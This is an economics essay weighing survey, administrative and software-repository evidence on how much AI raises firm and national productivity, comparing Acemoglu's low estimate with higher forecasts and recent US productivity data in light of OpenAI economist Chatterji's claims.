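Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest independent evidence in *Firm Data on AI*. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about how AI had affected their own firms over the previous three years. Sixty-nine per cent of the firms used some form of AI, but 89 per cent of executives reported no effect on sales per employee.

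The researchers counted a small effect as 2.5 per cent and a large one as 7.5 per cent, which gave an average gain of 0.29 per cent over the three years. For example, if ten firms in a hundred report a small gain and the others report none, the average is 0.25 per cent. The scale is coarse, so an executive who suspects a gain of half a per cent may well answer "no impact". Agents were also not yet widely used for most of the period.

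Low average use of AI helps to reconcile these answers with the hour a day that some workers report saving. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and employees in a parallel American survey used it for about 1.8. A few heavy users may save an hour a day, but the average worker is unlikely to save that much with a tool she uses for less than two hours a week.

Humlum and Vestergaard linked survey answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They compared how pay and hours changed after ChatGPT's launch for chatbot users and for similar non-users. They found no effect on either measure and could rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. This was also true of daily users and of workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff.

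Early-career employment fell in occupations exposed to AI in Denmark, as it did in the United States, but the firms that adopted chatbots weren't driving the decline.

This is weaker evidence against Chatterji than it may seem, because the researchers had no company revenue data after 2022 and so couldn't test output. If an accountant handles 10 per cent more clients in the same hours and for the same salary, her productivity rises and her employer keeps the gain. The researchers also found that users were more likely to have changed occupation, often into better-paid work, and they interpret the flat averages as the expected early stage of a J-curve.

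Software offers a more direct test because researchers can follow work from the first line of code to the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, rather than with a current non-user, because many current non-users may use AI privately.

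Tools that complete code as a developer types raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 per cent. But the number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50 per cent, and releases of finished software by 30 per cent. The 180 and 30 per cent figures aren't quite comparable. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't estimate an effect on releases for agents that work on their own, which can't release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose by 140 per cent and releases by 30 per cent, which is still a large gap.

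Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing code. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, at 0.25, meaning not easily at all. If the two inputs count equally, the output of a stage is

(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

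where A is the work that arrives from the AI-assisted stage and H is human effort, both starting at 1. If A rises by 180 per cent to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by 24 per cent. Even an infinite supply of code would raise it by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are an illustration, but the cap exists whenever the elasticity is below one.

The researchers then checked whether people used the extra software. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them or on SourceForge, the fourth marketplace studied. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The study leaves out software that companies build for internal use, such as a tool that lets a bank's staff approve loans in half the time. This is a serious gap for judging Chatterji's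 claim.

More code can also create more work later, because developers have to maintain it. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, a January 2026 study of coding agents, found that automated quality warnings rose by about 18 per cent and code complexity by about 35 per cent, even where the speed gains faded.

### Have firms just not reorganised yet?

Chatterji would probably reply that the firms in these studies were using new tools in old ways. Demirer interprets his own results similarly. He told Eastwood that they reflect workflows designed before AI, and he suggests making teams smaller and assigning more people to the late stages, where work now piles up.

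Some reorganisation seems to have begun. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found that routine clerical roles were shrinking and relative demand for skilled technical staff was growing. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) describes people using AI for tasks outside their occupation and making some of those tasks a regular part of their work.

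The reply is plausible, but it could explain away any disappointing result unless researchers compare firms that have reorganised with similar firms that haven't. The Danish workplaces that combined encouragement, tools and training are an early example. Their null result counts against Chatterji, but only slightly, because training people to use a chatbot is a much smaller change than redesigning a business, and because the study measured pay and hours rather than output. If the same comparison with revenue data from 2025 and 2026 also found no effect, his position would be much weaker.

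Executives told Yotzov and colleagues that they expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, compared with the gain of about 0.3 per cent they reported for the past three. American executives expected 2.3 per cent. The researchers plan to repeat the surveys twice a year, so these forecasts can be checked. If Chatterji is right, reported gains should climb well before the end of 2028. If executives still report about 0.3 per cent by then, and still expect larger gains in the following three years, it will be hard to blame the small gains on slow reorganisation.

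Software releases should begin to catch up with the amount of code being written as firms redesign testing and review. If releases catch up but people still don't use more software, the limit is demand, and reorganising software firms won't remove that limit.

OpenAI could run a better test than any of these. It could ask large customers to give agents and training to randomly chosen teams six months before the others. It could then publish what happened to sales, completed orders or error rates, whatever the result.

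## How much AI adds to national growth

Economists' estimates of how much AI will add to annual productivity growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point to several points. Chatterji doesn't appear to have published his own estimate. American productivity has been growing well, but the pickup began before most firms used AI, and the official data are so noisy that only the larger predicted effects would be visible.

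### What Chatterji expects

In Chatterji's account, spending on chips and data centres lifts GDP now, and gains from firms' use of AI come later. Pádua (2025), in *“Brazil can lead the world in AI”, says OpenAI’s lead economist*, quotes him as saying that AI will at first act like yeast, helping workers finish administrative tasks sooner so that they can produce more in the same time. He said AI could also speed up innovation, which may matter more in the long run. Innovation raises total factor productivity (TFP), and he said faster innovation would "contribute significantly to economic growth".

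Halving the time an office spends on invoices would give the economy a one-time gain, but if laboratories find useful materials twice as fast and keep doing so, better products arrive sooner every year.

Chatterji hasn't said how much AI will add to national growth. In an interview with D'Monte (2025), *Still figuring out how AI will move through the economy*, he cited other people's forecasts, which ranged from low single-digit to double-digit growth, as a sign of uncertainty. His caution is reasonable given that range, but it also means that neither strong nor weak growth would clearly prove him wrong.

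### The value GDP leaves out

Someone who would pay $30 a month for ChatGPT but uses the free version gets $30 a month of consumer surplus, the value beyond what she pays, but her use adds nothing to GDP. Chatterji said at Columbia Business School that much of AI's current value takes this form. On an April 2026 panel, which OpenAI posted as *Understanding the Labor Market Through Real-World Usage Data* (2026), he said people were doing a "tremendous amount of home production" with AI. Gregor Schubert, a finance professor at UCLA, gave examples such as planning trips and looking into health problems.

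The 2025 ChatGPT study that Chatterji co-wrote cites an estimate of this surplus by the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson. They found that American users would want $98 to give up generative AI for a month, which implies a surplus of at least $97 billion a year, or about a third of 1 per cent of US GDP. The figure is rough, since people find it hard to put a price on something they normally get free.

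Chatterji is right that GDP understates AI's benefits, but unmeasured value isn't the same as growth in output. If a man who used to pay an accountant $200 for his tax return now does it himself with free help from ChatGPT, he is better off, but GDP is no higher even if he spends the $200 on something else. His gain doesn't fund anyone's wages, and governments can't tax it.

GDP also leaves out most of the value of search engines, online maps and other free products, and did so long before ChatGPT. This omission understates growth only while the unmeasured value is rising. If the $97 billion doubled in a year, a broader measure of the economy would grow by about a third of a percentage point more than GDP that year. Alex Martin Richmond, a labour economist on Chatterji's team, said on the same panel that it is very difficult to work out how personal use translates into GDP.

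### Acemoglu's low estimate

The best-known sceptical estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated that year, he concluded that AI was unlikely to raise TFP by more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. That is about 0.07 points a year. His formula is

TFP gain = share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving

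The same reasoning works for a single firm. If deliveries make up 10 per cent of a bakery's costs and become 20 per cent cheaper, the bakery's total costs fall by 2 per cent.

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out Acemoglu's inputs. Of every $100 of GDP, about $19.90 comes from tasks that AI could help with. Acemoglu assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of that, or about $4.60. He expected AI to save 27 per cent of the labour cost of those tasks. Labour makes up 53.5 per cent of their total cost, so the overall saving is 14.4 per cent of the $4.60, or 66 cents.

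AI progress since then has cast doubt on all three main inputs. Acemoglu took the 19.9 per cent from a 2023 study of what language models could help with, before people began handing whole tasks to agents. The 23 per cent came from research on computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for its own system. Firms can now rent a general-purpose model, and Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year.

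The 27 per cent is roughly the average of two early experiments that Lane also cites. ChatGPT cut the time people took on writing tasks by 40 per cent in one, and an AI assistant helped customer-support agents resolve 15 per cent more issues an hour in the other. Today's models could save more time, but gains have tended to shrink outside experiments, so there is less evidence for raising this input. The gain executives reported to Yotzov and colleagues works out at about 0.1 points a year, close to Acemoglu's estimate.

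Acemoglu doesn't appear to have published a revision. The Stone Center, which he co-directs, still listed his estimate of 0.66 per cent when it updated its page in November 2026. The page compares his inputs with those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula in 2024 and got a result ten times as large.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% |
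| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel assumed three times as much exposure, about twice the profitable share and one and a half times the saving. The formula multiplies these differences together, so they reached their estimate without any single extreme assumption.

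At Acemoglu's saving of 14.4 per cent, TFP would rise by 4 per cent only if affected tasks made up about 28 per cent of GDP, six times his figure. That could happen if, for example, AI could help with 56 per cent of the economy and firms used it profitably for half of that.

If AI did all the labour in the tasks Acemoglu counts as affected, at no cost, it would save 53.5 per cent of the cost of those tasks, but the economy would gain only about 2.5 per cent. A larger gain would require firms to use AI for more kinds of work. This supports Chatterji's emphasis on diffusion, although more capable AI also widens the range of work that firms can give it.

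### From minutes saved to national output

OpenAI's business users said they saved 40 to 60 minutes per active day. The midpoint, 50 minutes, is about 10 per cent of an eight-hour day. National output wouldn't rise by that much, because many workers don't use AI, those who do won't turn every saved minute into output, and the extra work would have to be done with existing equipment and buildings.

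The table assumes that the people who save time earn average pay and that labour accounts for two-thirds of output, so a 1 per cent increase in effective labour raises output by about 0.67 per cent. The 41 per cent is the share of American workers who used generative AI for work in late 2025, and 15 minutes is close to the average saving that Humlum and Vestergaard found in Denmark.

| Workers who save time | Minutes saved per working day | Share of saved time that becomes output | Rise in national output |
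|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 15 | Half | 0.4% |
| 20% | 50 | Half | 0.7% |
| 41% | 50 | Half | 1.4% |
| 41% | 50 | All | 2.8% |
| All | 50 | All | 6.9% |

For instance, the third row is 0.41 × (50 ÷ 480) × ½ × ⅔, or 1.4 per cent.

The first row is the most realistic for now, because American employees use AI for an average of only about 22 minutes per working day, based on the weekly figure from Yotzov and colleagues. To match Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 per cent, almost every worker would have to save 50 minutes every day and put all of it into equally productive work. Agents could change this, because they can work for hours while the person who set the task does something else.

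### A higher level or faster growth

Each gain in the table happens once. If AI lets a country produce 1.4 per cent more, growth is faster while firms adopt AI and then returns to its old rate, unless AI keeps improving or people find new uses for it.

A ten-year forecast of output can't show whether AI will provide a temporary boost to growth or a lasting one. Suppose an economy with an output of 100 would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI. If AI gradually raises output by an extra 4 per cent over the first decade and then adds nothing more, output reaches about 127 after ten years and 188 after thirty. If AI instead raises annual growth to 2.4 per cent throughout, output is also about 127 after ten years, but 204 after thirty.

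Baily, Byrne and colleagues see generative AI as both a general-purpose technology and an invention that helps people make other inventions. They are optimistic that it will raise the level of productivity, but its contribution to growth will depend on how fast that rise happens.

Reuters' *AI may boost euro area productivity growth by 4% in 10 years* (2026) reported Lane's forecast for the euro area as more than 4 percentage points of extra productivity growth in total over ten years. In his speech, Lane estimated that AI would add 0.3 to 0.4 points a year to total factor productivity growth if adoption stays fast, and about 0.2 points a year if it follows the pace of earlier technologies. Reuters journalist Francesco Canepa put the slower case at 1.5 points or more over the decade.

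The European Central Bank's staff assumed that AI could affect 40 to 60 per cent of the euro area's GDP and would make the affected tasks 40 per cent more productive. In their slow case, 40 per cent of employees use AI after ten years. The bank's own survey found that 40 per cent already used it at work in 2025, so the slow case is out of date if judged by the number of users. But only 7 per cent of euro-area firms told the bank they used AI significantly, so many of those employees probably use it lightly, and the fast case may overstate their productivity gains so far.

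Lane also listed several higher forecasts. A 2025 OECD study projected that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in highly exposed countries such as the United States and Britain. In 2023 Goldman Sachs projected about 1.5 points, and McKinsey projected up to 3.4 for AI together with other automation. These forecasts are for labour productivity and Acemoglu's is for TFP, so they aren't directly comparable.

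If AI automates research, growth could be much faster than after electricity or computing, because AI would speed up the invention of other technologies and of better AI. Carollo and colleagues think AI tools already speed up research, and give OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics as an example. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, describe an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15 per cent a year. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect an explosion in AI capabilities but think growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as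 a more reasonable baseline. One obstacle is what Lane calls the "weakest link". If AI designs a thousand promising drugs a year but hospitals can test only fifty, the shortage of trials limits how many reach patients. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists put the probability of extremely advanced AI by 2030 at 14 per cent on average. Even in that case, the median economist expected changes on the scale of America's best recent periods for productivity.

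### What the productivity data show

US output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the latest quarter it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Single quarters are a poor guide because the rate swings widely, from 5.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.8 per cent in the fourth quarter.

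Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who helped develop the J-curve idea, thinks the payoff from AI has begun. In February 2026 he calculated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy had kept growing, so output per worker must have risen more than people thought. Brynjolfsson took this as the start of a "harvest phase" after years of investment, but said confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth.

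The official figures came in lower. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, which relays the Bureau of Labor Statistics' release, gives productivity growth of 2.1 per cent for 2025 as an annual average, or 2.5 per cent from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025. Growth has not sped up since, though one would expect it to if the gains from AI were starting to arrive. The bureau put average growth over the current business cycle, which began in late 2019, at 2.2 per cent a year, slightly above the 2025 annual average.

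The timing also makes AI an unlikely main cause of the pickup. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the pickup to the beginning of 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT's launch and too early for many firms to have reorganised around it. Carollo and colleagues attribute most of the pickup to earlier factors. The Next Web's *AI’s hopes and fears take over the world’s big central-bank gathering* (2026) describes growth in 2025 as more like a recovery from a weak patch than a step change. New equipment could also explain some of the pickup, since the official quarterly figures measure output per hour rather than total factor productivity.

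The evidence for an effect is better in particular industries. According to Ma, Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics pointed out that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell, and concluded that AI was making a large contribution. Many firms in this sector use AI heavily, but some also sell to companies building AI systems, and those sales would raise their output even if their own staff never used AI.

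The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, estimates AI's effects indirectly. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* suggests, based on its main model, that AI raises productivity, but the results are less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

The national data couldn't confirm or rule out most of the forecasts. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised estimated average productivity growth over the business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year. That 0.2-point revision is nearly three times Acemoglu's annual effect and about as large as Lane's slow case. An effect as large as the 1.5 points a year that Goldman Sachs projected would be easier to detect. If AI were already adding that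 much, productivity would have grown by only about 0.6 per cent over the past year without it, less than half its average in the decade before 2025.
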